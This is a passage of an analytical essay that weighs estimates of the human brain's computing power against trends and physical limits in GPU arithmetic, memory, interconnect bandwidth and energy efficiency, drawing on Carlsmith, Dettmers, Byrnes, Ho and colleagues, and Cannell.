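The formula also combines each of the last five states of a synapse with each of the last five states of a branch, which adds a factor of 25. Byrnes would instead keep a running state for each neuron and update it at every step, rather than recompute it from past states. Because most synapses have received no signal for hundreds of milliseconds, skipping them saves roughly another factor of ten. Together these savings come to a factor of about 60,000, close to Byrnes's own figure of 50,000.

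Dividing Dettmers's estimate by 50,000 gives about 2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, but Byrnes asked readers not to treat that as his own estimate. He only wanted to show that the formula overcounts. He deferred on the actual requirement to Joseph Carlsmith, who had consulted more than 30 experts for Open Philanthropy's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). In December 2025, Byrnes added a note that he was more confident in his criticism than ever.

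Purkinje cells, large neurons in the cerebellum at the back of the brain, show how much the multiplication matters. Dettmers gives each one 100,000 synapses and about 10,000 branches, so his formula assigns 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s to the brain's 100 million Purkinje cells. That is nearly half his total for the brain, although only about one neuron in 860 is a Purkinje cell. Byrnes's first two corrections reduce the estimate for these cells to about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s.

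Dettmers also believes that the cerebellum does almost all of the brain's computation. A very small number of people have no cerebellum, and Carlsmith cites reports that the intelligence of some of them is only mildly affected. Others have severe impairments, and tasks that require fine movement may well depend on the cerebellum. But if most of the brain's computation happens there, much of it probably isn't necessary for reasoning or language.

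### The biology left out of the formula

Dettmers called his estimate a lower bound and listed a dozen processes the formula leaves out. They include signals from the cell body back into the dendrites, direct electrical contacts between neurons, and the activity of glia, the brain's other cells. A neuron also contains billions of proteins, some of which change how it responds or which genes it uses. The formula also omits learning, because nobody knows how the brain learns.

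Byrnes replied that replacing a complicated biological process doesn't necessarily take much computation. Animals produce rhythms with circuits of neurons so intricate that they have puzzled neuroscientists for generations, but a programmer can produce a rhythm with one line of code that computes a sine wave. Similarly, a detailed physical model of a transistor is very complicated, but only a small part of that complexity contributes to a computer's calculations.

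Carlsmith considered many of the same processes and thought they would add little to the total. A glial cell uses only about 3 percent as much energy as a neuron, so glia probably don't do most of the brain's computation. Neurons' electric fields change the voltage of other neurons by less than half a millivolt, while a neuron at rest needs a change of about 15 millivolts to fire. Carlsmith admitted that he relied heavily on what neuroscientists consider important, and that their views may partly reflect what their instruments can measure. Dettmers could fairly say that electrical spikes get more attention than proteins because they are easier to record. But to make up for Byrnes's corrections, the missing processes would have to take 50,000 times as much computation as all the signalling that Byrnes kept. Dettmers estimated only one item on his list, the signals travelling backwards, and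 thought they might almost double the total.

Better evidence for such a high number appeared in 2020, when Beniaguev and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the behaviour of a single cortical neuron. They needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each. Carlsmith calculated that this network uses about 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s, which comes to about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for a whole brain.

He gave the result limited weight. The network predicted the output of a detailed computer model of a neuron. When the researchers removed one type of receptor from that model, a network with a single layer of 128 units was enough. They also thought a more thorough search would probably find a smaller network for the full model. And predicting a system can take far more computation than anyone could use the system to perform, as when a supercomputer forecasts the path of a hurricane.

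### Carlsmith's estimates

| Method | Basis of the estimate | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between cells, and the operations needed to model each one | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional, from simple vision programs | Detecting edges and motion as the retina does, scaled up to the brain | 10¹² to 10¹⁵ |
| Functional, from neural networks | Predicting the signals of retinal cells, scaled up to the brain | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
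| Limit | The least energy that erasing a bit can take, and the brain's 20 watts | at most 7 × 10²¹ |
| Communication | The balance of communication and arithmetic in supercomputers | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith trusts the mechanistic method most. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each receives an average of 0.1 to 1 spikes a second. Adding a spike's effect to the neuron's voltage takes at least one operation, and 100 would leave room for complications such as learning. Multiplying these numbers gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Computing when each neuron fires adds about the same amount.

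The firing rate is low because spikes use a lot of energy. At an average of 13 spikes a second, the brain's neurons would need more energy than the whole body uses. Dettmers mentioned an average of 200 spikes a second when he described Kurzweil's method, but that rate is impossible on this evidence. Dettmers's own formula only makes sense if the 200 stands for time steps, as Byrnes assumes.

Carlsmith's range assumes that a program can ignore a synapse while it is silent. If the program had to update every synapse every millisecond, it would need 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP/s even at one operation per update.

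The functional method avoids this problem by looking only at what a part of the brain achieves, not how. But its estimate depends on which achievements are counted. An image classifier that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s can sort pictures into 1,000 categories roughly as accurately as a person. Dettmers objected that naming things is a small part of vision. He can look at a plant he can't name and still judge its age, how it would feel to the touch, and how much water it needs. Much of the difference between the two retina estimates also comes from what they count. The low one covers only edges and motion, while the high one covers every signal that a retinal cell sends.

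Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. He saw a less than 10 percent chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is necessary. He is a philosopher by training and warns that the experts he spoke to may have leaned towards low numbers. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on simulating whole brains, participants tended to choose a level of detail that would take between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s. But they wanted to copy brains, which may take much more detail than performing the same tasks.

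All of these numbers are estimates of what would be enough. Carlsmith compares this to counting the bricks in an existing bridge, which shows how many bricks are sufficient but not how few would do. Dettmers needs the minimum, because his argument wouldn't apply to a machine that does the same work in a simpler way.

Counting a system's parts can give a poor estimate of how much computation it does. NVIDIA's V100 chip has about 20 billion transistors and runs at about a billion cycles per second. Someone who didn't understand the chip might assume one operation per transistor per cycle and estimate 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is about 200,000 times the roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s the chip actually performs. The same method could also give too low an estimate for the brain, if important computation takes place inside the parts treated as simple.

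### Communication in the brain and in clusters

Counting operations doesn't show whether data can reach the processors in time, and Carlsmith assumed that it would. He passed on rough communication estimates from Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised Open Philanthropy, without checking them. A hundred billion neurons that each fire about once a second, at about 10 bits per spike, send around 10¹¹ bytes a second. Most of this goes to nearby neurons, and Christiano estimated that only about 10⁹ bytes a second travel across the brain.

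| | Brain | One H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Short-distance communication (bytes per second) | 10¹¹ to nearby neurons | 3.4 × 10¹² from its own memory |
| Long-distance communication (bytes per second) | 10⁹ across the brain | 5 × 10¹⁰ over the network |
| Memory (bytes) | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, at one per synapse | 8 × 10¹⁰ |
| Arithmetic (FLOP/s) | 10¹⁵, in Carlsmith's central estimate | 10¹⁵ |
| Power (watts) | 20 | about 1,400, with its share of the server |

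If these estimates are roughly right, a single H100 has over 30 times the brain's short-distance bandwidth and 50 times its long-distance bandwidth. Its arithmetic speed matches Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain. But storing one byte for every synapse would take the memory of 1,250 to 12,500 H100s, so engineers would need a cluster even if one chip could do all the arithmetic.

The brain's wiring is harder to match than its total traffic. A neuron's output fibre branches to reach each target cell directly, while the chips in a cluster share a limited number of links. In the worst case, every spike would have to cross the network separately for every synapse it reaches. That would be 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ messages a second, or about 1.25 × 10¹³ to 1.25 × 10¹⁵ bytes a second at 10 bits each. The network connections of 1,250 chips can carry about 6 × 10¹³ bytes a second, and those of 12,500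 chips ten times that. The low end of the traffic range would use about a fifth of the smaller network's capacity, and the high end would need about twice the larger network's capacity. Each message would also need an address, which the brain's fixed wiring makes unnecessary. But the real traffic should be much lighter, because engineers could put neurons that communicate often on the same chip and send each chip one message for all the synapses there.

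AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, used a different measure, traversed edges per second (TEPS), which is the number of connections a computer can follow each second while it searches a large random network. If each spike at a synapse counts as following one connection, the brain achieves 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. Eight leading supercomputers each did about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every TEPS. At that ratio, the brain's TEPS would correspond to 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

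That last step is weak because it assumes that brains and computers have the same ratio of communication to arithmetic. The ratio varies even among computers, since arithmetic speed grew more than network bandwidth from the H100 to the B200. The communication estimate is more useful by itself. Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer that cost about $1 billion, does 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. If the ratio used in that step held for Fugaku, it would reach about 7 × 10¹⁴ TEPS, slightly more than the top of the range for the brain.

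Computers have a much clearer advantage in latency. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 100 metres a second, so crossing 15 centimetres of brain takes 1.5 milliseconds. In that time, a signal in a cable travels more than 200 kilometres. A cluster could do about 550 matrix multiplications in sequence during one of Dettmers's 5-millisecond time steps, using Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's figure of 9 microseconds each.

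Slow links are therefore unlikely to prevent a present-day cluster from running something like a brain at a brain's speed, although training one would require much faster steps.

### What the brain proves

Brains show that general intelligence doesn't require as much power as a power station produces, though Dettmers limits his claim to machines that people can build. Brains also show that it doesn't require fast links, because nerve signals travel a million times more slowly than signals in a cable.

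The brain doesn't prove that digital chips can do the same work at a reasonable cost. Neurons may rely on chemical reactions and continuously changing voltages that use very little of a cell's energy, while a digital computer would need many operations to imitate each of them. Carlsmith lists this among the reasons his estimates could be too low. The power needed depends on which estimate is right. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, one H100 would be enough, and it draws about 70 times as much power as a brain. At Dettmers's estimate of 10²¹ FLOP/s, running a single mind would take about 1.1 million H100s and 1.5 gigawatts. Companies started building gigawatt-scale systems in 2026, so a machine of that size is conceivable, but it would be far too expensive a way to replace one worker.

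Human-level intelligence also needs the right program, not just enough hardware. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986. But Carlsmith reports that nobody has built a simulated worm that behaves like a real one in a wide range of situations. Computing power doesn't seem to be the main obstacle there, so a computer that matches the brain's FLOP/s would not automatically match its abilities.

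### What learning costs

A brain spends decades learning before it can do most skilled work, and a machine's training has to replace those decades. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, estimate the computation this takes by multiplying the brain's computing speed by 30 years, or about 9.5 × 10⁸ seconds. They put the brain's speed at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s and the training of a human-level system at roughly 10³⁰ FLOP. The table applies the same calculation to other estimates of the brain's speed.

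| Brain's speed (FLOP/s) | 30 years of brain activity (FLOP) | Compared with training runs |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ | 15 percent of Llama 3 70B |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ | a fifth of Grok 4 |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ | about 50 times the size at which H100 clusters become inefficient, and a twentieth of the latency wall |

If the highest estimate is right, the limits on data movement that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated become a real obstacle to general AI. A training run of 10³⁰ FLOP could still be completed in three months, but only with chips running well below capacity or much better links between them. If the lowest estimate is right, training runs exceeded a human lifetime of computation years ago, and Grok 4's used about 500 times that amount. Since not everyone accepts Grok 4 as general AI, either the brain does more than 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, current methods produce less learning per operation than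 the brain does, or people are born with much of what they need.

Evolution could account for much of that inheritance. Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, estimated the computation needed to train general AI in several ways. Her estimates, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders review, range from about 10²⁴ FLOP for a single human lifetime to about 10⁵⁰ FLOP for all animals in evolutionary history. If developers had to repeat all of evolution, they would need far more computation than any training run that anyone has seriously projected.

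Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider the human lifetime the better guide. A person inherits evolution's results through the genome, which holds only billions of bits, much of it repetitive. They find it implausible that so little data could contain the results of vastly more computation than a brain does in a lifetime.

This argument isn't convincing, because a short answer can take a very long search to find. Carlsmith mentions RSA-240, a number of about 800 bits that is the product of two primes. The primes fit on a few lines, but finding them took the equivalent of about 900 years on a single processor core. Similarly, the size of the genome limits how much information people inherit, but not how much trial and error it took to produce that information. Developers do have advantages over evolution, though, because they can design a network deliberately and train it on text written by people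 who have already benefited from evolution and education.

The time that practice takes is another obstacle, according to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. People learn most skills by trying something, seeing the result and trying again. An AI chef can't bake a hundred soufflés one after another any faster than a human chef can, however fast its chips are. They therefore gave only a 40 percent chance that developers would find a way around this by 2043, assuming that the right algorithms existed. Simulations would help with some skills, and so would many robots that share what they learn. Neither the problem nor these remedies involve the links between chips.

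### Human work for $25 an hour

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their essay for an Open Philanthropy contest about AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate in applied physics. They multiplied ten probabilities to estimate a 0.4 percent chance of such AI by 2043. The lowest was a 16 percent chance that running the equivalent of one human worker would cost less than $25 an hour.

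They multiplied the usual estimate of the brain's speed, 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, by about 100,000. They took a factor of about 1,000 from Beniaguev and colleagues, whose network used about 1,000 artificial neurons to imitate one real neuron. They applied the remaining factor of 100 because they think a neuron is still computing whether to fire between spikes. They assumed that an H100 does 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s and rents for $2.50 an hour.

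| FLOP/s needed | H100s | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | $2.50 |
| 10¹⁶ | 10 | $25 |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 | $250 |
| 10²⁰ | 100,000 | $250,000 |
| 10²¹ | 1,000,000 | $2.5 million |

These assumptions were generous to AI. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figures imply a price of 69 cents for 10¹⁸ FLOP. But the cheapest H100 they found in May 2023 cost $4.76 an hour, and the chips in Meta's and DeepSeek's large training runs delivered only about 0.4 × 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s each. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculate that 10¹⁸ FLOP cost over a dollar at 2024 rental prices. If hardware performance per dollar has since grown by Epoch AI's factor of 1.35 a year, the price in late 2026 is about 55 cents or somewhat more, so $25 an hour still buys roughly 10¹⁶ FLOP/s.

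That amount lies inside Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, so the result of the test depends almost entirely on the estimate of the brain's computation. At Carlsmith's central estimate, the arithmetic for one human-equivalent worker cost $2.50 an hour by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 2023 figures. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought an improvement of at least 100,000 times was needed. They expected better hardware to provide a 10- to 100-fold improvement within 15 years, and thought most of the rest would have to come from AI that needs less computation than a brain. They allowed for this possibility, giving an 80 percent chance that general AI would need between one ten-thousandth and ten thousand times as much computation as a brain.

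Memory could make even the low estimates expensive. The 1,250 to 12,500 H100s needed to store one byte per synapse would cost about $3,000 to $31,000 an hour if they served a single mind. But many copies of that mind could share the same stored parameters, as a batch of requests does in present models. With 1,250 copies sharing the smaller cluster, each would again cost $2.50 an hour. This works only if the copies stay identical, because if each kept learning from its own experience, as people do, the cluster would also have to store what each had learned.

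At the highest estimates, passing the test would require much more energy-efficient computation as well as cheaper chips. A million H100s draw about 1.4 gigawatts, which would cost about $150,000 an hour at the electricity price Dettmers used for Tianhe-2.

Failing the test would not make general AI infeasible. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think general AI is possible and even likely, and their definition deliberately excludes superhuman systems that are too expensive for ordinary work. Nobody would employ a machine as a pharmacist at $250,000 an hour, but a government might pay $250 million for a thousand hours of research that no human could do.

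## How far chips and the links between them can still improve

In 2015 Dettmers estimated that interconnect bandwidth doubled only about every three years, and he expected that rate to determine how fast AI would advance. The table lists NVIDIA's published specifications for eleven years of new products, which can be used to test his estimate. Arithmetic rates are for 16-bit numbers, except the M40's, which is for 32-bit numbers. Link speeds count one direction only.

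| Year | Chip | Arithmetic (trillion FLOP/s) | Own memory (TB/s) | Links within the group (TB/s) | Network connection (Gbit/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | M40 | 7 | 0.29 | 0.016 | 100 |
| 2017 | V100 | 125 | 0.9 | 0.15 | 100 |
| 2020 | A100 | 312 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 200 |
| 2022 | H100 | 989 | 3.35 | 0.45 | 400 |
| 2024 | B200 | 2,250 | 8 | 0.9 | 400 |
| 2026 | Rubin | 4,000 | 22 | 1.8 | 1,600 |

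The network in the first row is InfiniBand, a technology common in supercomputers, which had just reached 100 Gbit/s. In the older machines, several chips often shared one such connection. Dividing the number of years by the number of doublings gives these doubling times:

| | 2015 to 2026 | 2017 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1.2 years | 1.8 years |
| Own memory | 1.8 years | 2.0 years |
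| Links within the group | 1.6 years | 2.5 years |
| Network connection | 2.8 years | 2.3 years |

Dettmers's estimate that network bandwidth doubles every three years was good, although how well it holds up depends heavily on the end date. Bandwidth had doubled only twice in the nine years to 2024, and then NVIDIA quadrupled it in one generation. The links within a group of chips improved faster than he expected, mostly because NVIDIA replaced the standard connection between a computer's components with its own NVLink.

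His prediction about memory was further off. In 2015 he saw nothing that could raise memory bandwidth much once stacked memory arrived, but stacked memory itself has become about 24 times faster since the V100. If practical speed had grown as fast as memory bandwidth rather than network bandwidth, his 21 doublings would take about 37 years instead of 63.

### The memory wall

In 1995 the computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee warned of a "memory wall". Suppose a processor does one operation per cycle and finds the data for four out of five operations in its cache. If fetching the data for the fifth from main memory takes more than five cycles, memory limits the program's speed and a faster processor doesn't help.

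Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, found that over 20 years, peak arithmetic rates grew 3-fold every two years, memory bandwidth 1.6-fold and interconnect bandwidth 1.4-fold. Over the whole period, arithmetic became 60,000 times faster, memory 100 times and interconnects 30 times. On that trend, interconnect bandwidth doubles every four years, which is slower than Dettmers assumed.

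In the newest chips, bandwidth has grown faster than computing speed. A V100 has to do about 140 operations for each byte it reads from its own memory to stay busy. That number rose to 295 for the H100, then fell to 281 for the B200 and about 180 for Rubin. For data from the network, the number rose from 10,000 on the V100 to 45,000 on the B200, then fell to 20,000 on Rubin.

The gap still widens if developers use the low-precision formats that NVIDIA now favours. Rubin's 16-bit arithmetic is less than twice as fast as the B200's, but its 4-bit arithmetic is almost four times as fast. When Rubin trains with 4-bit numbers, it has to use each number it reads about 800 times, compared with about 280 times for a V100 with 16-bit numbers. So in nine years the requirement rose by about 30 percent for developers who stayed with 16-bit numbers and nearly tripled for those who moved to 4-bit.

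Gholami and colleagues suggest that designers should give up some peak arithmetic speed for a better balance between arithmetic and memory, and that programmers should have chips do extra arithmetic to save memory. During training, for example, a chip can discard intermediate results from the forward pass and recompute them for the backward pass. This can cut training's memory use by a factor of five while adding 20 percent more computation.

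### Performance per dollar since 2018

Dettmers wrote in 2025 that GPU performance per dollar had peaked around 2018. The leading chip then, the V100, sold for about $10,000. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a report that an H100 cost $30,000 in August 2023. NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2024 that a Blackwell chip such as the B200 would cost $30,000 to $40,000.

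| Chip | Price | 16-bit arithmetic per dollar (billion FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth per dollar (MB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | $10,000 | 12.5 | 90 |
| H100 | $30,000 | 33 | 112 |
| B200 | $35,000 | 64 | 229 |

Taken literally, Dettmers's claim is wrong. Arithmetic per dollar grew about fivefold between the V100 and the B200, even without counting the gains from 8-bit and 4-bit numbers, which he considers one-time tricks. The V100 already had special circuits for matrix multiplication, so they can't explain the growth either. His claim is closer to true for memory bandwidth. Bandwidth per dollar rose only about a quarter from the V100 to the H100, although it then doubled with the B200.

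These are rough prices for single chips, excluding servers and networks, and they include NVIDIA's large profit margin. If competition reduced that margin, performance per dollar would rise even if the hardware didn't improve, so the price trend is a poor guide to physical limits.

### Stacks, racks, fibres and wafers

Most of the growth in memory bandwidth came from adding wires. The M40 exchanged data with its memory over 384 wires, while a Rubin chip uses 16,384, or 43 times as many. Each wire is only about 1.8 times as fast. Manufacturers can add so many wires because they stack memory chips right beside the processor, where thousands of very short wires can reach them. But reading a memory cell takes about as long as before, so stacking improves bandwidth much more than latency.

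Rack-scale systems improve both bandwidth and latency between chips. In NVIDIA's rack, the fast links connect 72 Blackwell chips instead of eight. Messages also arrive sooner because they pass through one layer of switches and skip the ordinary network. The copper cables limit the rack's size, because signals this fast fade in them after a metre or two.

Optical links remove that constraint. Light can travel hundreds of metres through a glass fibre with little loss, so engineers can extend fast connections beyond one rack. Google already links thousands of its TPUs this way. But fibres don't shorten the delay, because light in glass travels at about 200,000 kilometres a second, roughly as fast as a signal in a copper cable, and converting between electricity and light takes extra time. In Google's largest TPU v5p system, a message between two chips may also have to pass through as many as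 32 links.

Wafer-sized chips avoid many of the links between chips. Manufacturers normally cut a silicon wafer into dozens of chips, but the company Cerebras keeps it nearly whole. Its WSE-3 has 900,000 small cores, each with its own nearby memory, and a combined memory bandwidth of 21,000 TB/s. It needs to do only about six operations per byte moved to reach its advertised peak of 125,000 trillion FLOP/s. Bandwidth and latency both improve because most data travels only millimetres. But the wafer holds only 44 gigabytes, about half as much as an H100, so a large model needs many wafers or slower external memory for its parameters.

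These designs help most when combined because, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found, a cluster that improves only bandwidth or only latency is soon limited by the other. *AI+HW 2035* (2026), a research agenda for AI hardware, lists latency, bandwidth and coordination among the dominant problems once a model runs on many chips. It calls for keeping the fastest memory close to the processor and supplementing it with cheaper, slower layers.

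### How much efficiency is left

The best-known physical limit on computing comes from the physicist Rolf Landauer, who argued in 1961 that erasing a bit must release at least

$$E = kT \ln 2$$

of heat, where $k$ is Boltzmann's constant and $T$ is the absolute temperature. At 300 kelvin (27 °C), that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An erased memory cell goes from two possible states to one. The second law of thermodynamics doesn't allow the total number of possible states to shrink, so the surroundings have to make up for the loss by heating up.

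Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates that an operation on 8-bit numbers has to erase about 10 bits. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit would then limit chips to about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, some three million times what present chips achieve. Ordinary chips are not expected to get close, because they use far more than the minimum energy to switch reliably and charge their wires.

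Ho and colleagues therefore calculated a limit for conventional chips. They add the energy for switching transistors to the energy for charging the wires between them:

$$E = NQ + N C L V^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of transistors that switch during one operation, each with at least one wire to charge, and $Q$ is the energy per switch. $C$ is the capacitance of a wire per metre (the charge it stores per volt), $L$ is the average wire length and $V$ is the voltage. The table gives the values they consider possible for the best chip anyone could build, for operations on 4-bit numbers.

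| Quantity | Range at the limit |
|---|---|
| Switches per operation, $N$ | 30 to 3,000 |
| Energy per switch, $Q$ | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules |
| Capacitance per metre, $C$ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ to 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads |
| Length per wire, $L$ | 12.5 to 190 nanometres |
| Voltage, $V$ | 0.1 to 0.6 volts |

The lowest number of switches comes from a very compact circuit for multiplying 4-bit numbers, which has about 300 transistors, around a tenth of which switch at a time. Wire energy grows with the square of the voltage, so going from today's 0.7 volts to 0.1 would cut that energy by a factor of 49. Capacitance per metre is harder to improve and has stayed about the same since at least 2007.

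Ho and colleagues drew random values from these ranges and arrived at a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. The circuit needed to multiply two numbers grows with the square of their length, so this corresponds to about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per joule on 16-bit numbers. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹², which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. The uncertainty is about a factor of five either way, so the true improvement could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold.

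Ho and colleagues cite an earlier finding that GPU energy efficiency doubles about every 2.7 years. At that pace, a 207-fold improvement takes about 21 years, from the H100's release in 2022 to around 2043. The B200 matches that pace, with about 1.6 times the H100's efficiency after two years.

In 2020, Dettmers guessed that hardware could improve about another 100-fold, which is close to this estimate. His pessimism about general AI therefore comes from how much computation he thinks it needs and how soon he expects the improvement to stop, not from an unusual view of the physics of chips.

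The estimate covers only digital chips that use electric charge, keep memory separate from logic and lose nearly all the energy of each switching operation as heat. Analog chips, optical computing and chips that compute inside their memory could all do better. Reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits and recover most of the energy they use, could too. None of these has come close to replacing the GPU for training large models.

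### What distance costs

Moving data takes far more energy than arithmetic. The figures below are based on the energy-per-bit values that Ho and colleagues collected for current hardware.

| Operation on a 16-bit number | Energy (trillionths of a joule) | Arithmetic for the same energy |
|---|---|---|
| One arithmetic operation | 0.15 | 1 operation |
| Sending it across a chip | 9.6 | 64 operations |
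| Reading it from main memory | 80 | about 530 operations |
| Sending it to another chip | 16 to 160 | about 110 to 1,100 operations |

An H100 has to use each 16-bit number it reads from memory about 590 times to keep its arithmetic units busy. At that rate, arithmetic and memory reads take about the same amount of energy. A program that reuses its data less therefore runs slower and spends most of its energy moving numbers.

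Dettmers claimed that the resources needed to move data grow with the square of the distance. This is true of the delay of a plain wire on a chip, because a longer wire has both more resistance and more capacitance to charge. If $r$ and $c$ are the resistance and capacitance per millimetre, the delay over a distance $x$ is roughly $rcx^2$, so a wire twice as long takes four times as long to carry a signal.

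Chip designers avoid this with repeaters, small amplifiers that divide a long wire into short ones. With $k$ segments and a delay of $t$ per repeater, the total is

$$k\left(rc\left(\frac{x}{k}\right)^2 + t\right) = \frac{rcx^2}{k} + kt$$

The delay is shortest when repeaters divide the wire into $x\sqrt{rc/t}$ segments. It is then $2x\sqrt{rct}$, which grows in proportion to distance. Suppose a plain wire takes 100 trillionths of a second for the first millimetre and each repeater adds 25 trillionths. A signal would take 10 billionths of a second to cross 10 millimetres of plain wire, but 1 billionth if the wire were divided into 20 segments. Over 20 millimetres, the plain wire would take 40 billionths of a second and the divided wire would take 2 billionths.

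The energy for each bit also grows in proportion to distance, since a wire twice as long has twice the capacitance. Repeaters add some energy and take up space, but they don't bring back growth with the square of distance. Larger caches are slower, as Dettmers wrote, but distance grows more slowly than capacity, since a flat memory with four times the capacity is only about twice as wide.

The speed of light sets a minimum delay, but delays in present clusters are well above it. Light takes half a microsecond to travel through 100 metres of fibre, while Erdil and Schneider-Joseph estimated that a matrix multiplication and the exchange of its results together take at least 9 microseconds. So most of the delay within a building comes from chips, switches and software. If the total were cut tenfold to 0.9 microseconds, light could cover only 180 metres of fibre in that time, so chips that exchange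 results at every step would have to stand close together.

Heat makes it hard to pack processors closely. An H100 gives off up to 700 watts from about 8 square centimetres of silicon, roughly ten times as much per square centimetre as a kitchen hotplate. If engineers stacked ten such processors, the heat would grow tenfold but the top surface would stay the same size. Memory is easier to stack because it runs cooler.

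Heat is less of an obstacle for a whole cluster. Water flowing at one litre per second carries away 42 kilowatts as it warms by 10 degrees. A rack of 72 Blackwell chips draws around 120 kilowatts, so about 3 litres per second can cool it. Engineers can add racks and pumps, but the links get longer as the cluster spreads out.

### Cannell's case for the efficient brain

Jacob Cannell, an engineer who writes about AI and neuroscience, has argued that the brain is close to the best energy efficiency conventional computing can reach, because sending signals through wiring takes energy. He was replying to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who expects an AI to improve itself very quickly and who estimated that the brain is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit allows. If Cannell is right, such an AI could not find a millionfold improvement in conventional hardware.

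*$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency* (Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) reproduces Cannell's summary of the argument. Parts of a computer can't shrink below a few nanometres, and each needs several times Landauer's minimum energy to work reliably and fast. Cannell treats a wire as a row of such parts, each copying the signal to the next, so the energy needed to send a signal grows with the wire's length. The brain keeps this energy low by storing data where it computes, in the synapses. He concludes that the brain uses its roughly 10 watts efficiently, and that chips are approaching the same efficiency limits by a different route.

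Two physicists who spoke with Open Philanthropy for its study of the brain doubted that the brain is anywhere near Landauer's limit. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel gives the example of cells that use billions of molecules to communicate roughly 5 bits. In *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert similarly says that a neuron needs very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its output fibre.

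DaemonicSigil (2023) disputes the physics more directly in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*. Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, known as Landauer's limit, but none for moving one. A hard drive drifting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without using energy. Reliability doesn't necessarily take much energy either, because a computer could in principle recover most of the energy that represents a bit and lose only the Landauer minimum. Cannell had estimated about 6,000 electronvolts for the analog equivalent of an 8-bit multiplication, whereas DaemonicSigil calculates that the minimum for a digital one is below 0.32 electronvolts.

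Cannell answered that he meant conventional computers, which can't recover this energy, and agreed to state the qualification more carefully. Optical and superconducting links avoid the losses, but he considers them too bulky or impractical for the dense wiring inside a chip. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), he restated his claim as a trade-off in which a design could beat the brain on energy only by giving up size, speed or resistance to errors.

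Steven Byrnes disputes even the limit for ordinary wires in *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023). A transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch reliably, he argues, but a wire could carry a readable signal at about 0.7 millivolts. Chips use the higher voltage for both, and because energy use grows with the square of the voltage, their wires use about 500,000 times more energy than necessary.

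Closing this gap would take a switch that works at very low voltage, or billions of tiny converters that raise the voltage at the end of each wire. Byrnes lists several candidates, including microscopic mechanical switches. He thinks some rest on sound physics but doesn't expect them in commercial chips soon. His argument refutes the claim of a fundamental limit on wires, but Cannell's practical claim still mostly holds for chips that manufacturers now know how to make.

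The estimate by Ho and colleagues provides a rough check on that practical claim. Cannell credits the brain with about 10¹⁴ synaptic operations a second at 10 watts, or 10⁻¹³ joules each. An H100 uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per 16-bit operation, and Ho and colleagues estimate that the best possible conventional chip would use about 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁵. By this measure, conventional chips could eventually become about 30 times more efficient than the brain. But a synapse also stores and adjusts its own strength, so one synaptic operation is probably equivalent to several chip operations, and the advantage may be much smaller. The brain could well be within about a factor of ten of the conventional limit, though still very far from the thermodynamic one.

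### Why an efficiency limit doesn't cap computation

A machine doesn't have to be as efficient as a brain. One commenter on Gietelink Oldenziel's post pointed out that an AI using a thousand times as much power as a brain would still cost less in electricity than a worker on the minimum wage. At 20 kilowatts and 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, it would cost $2 an hour. Cannell replied that all the world's electricity could power only about 250 million such machines, but he agreed that the supply of GPUs would run out long before the electricity did. Efficiency matters more for robots, which have to carry their power supply.

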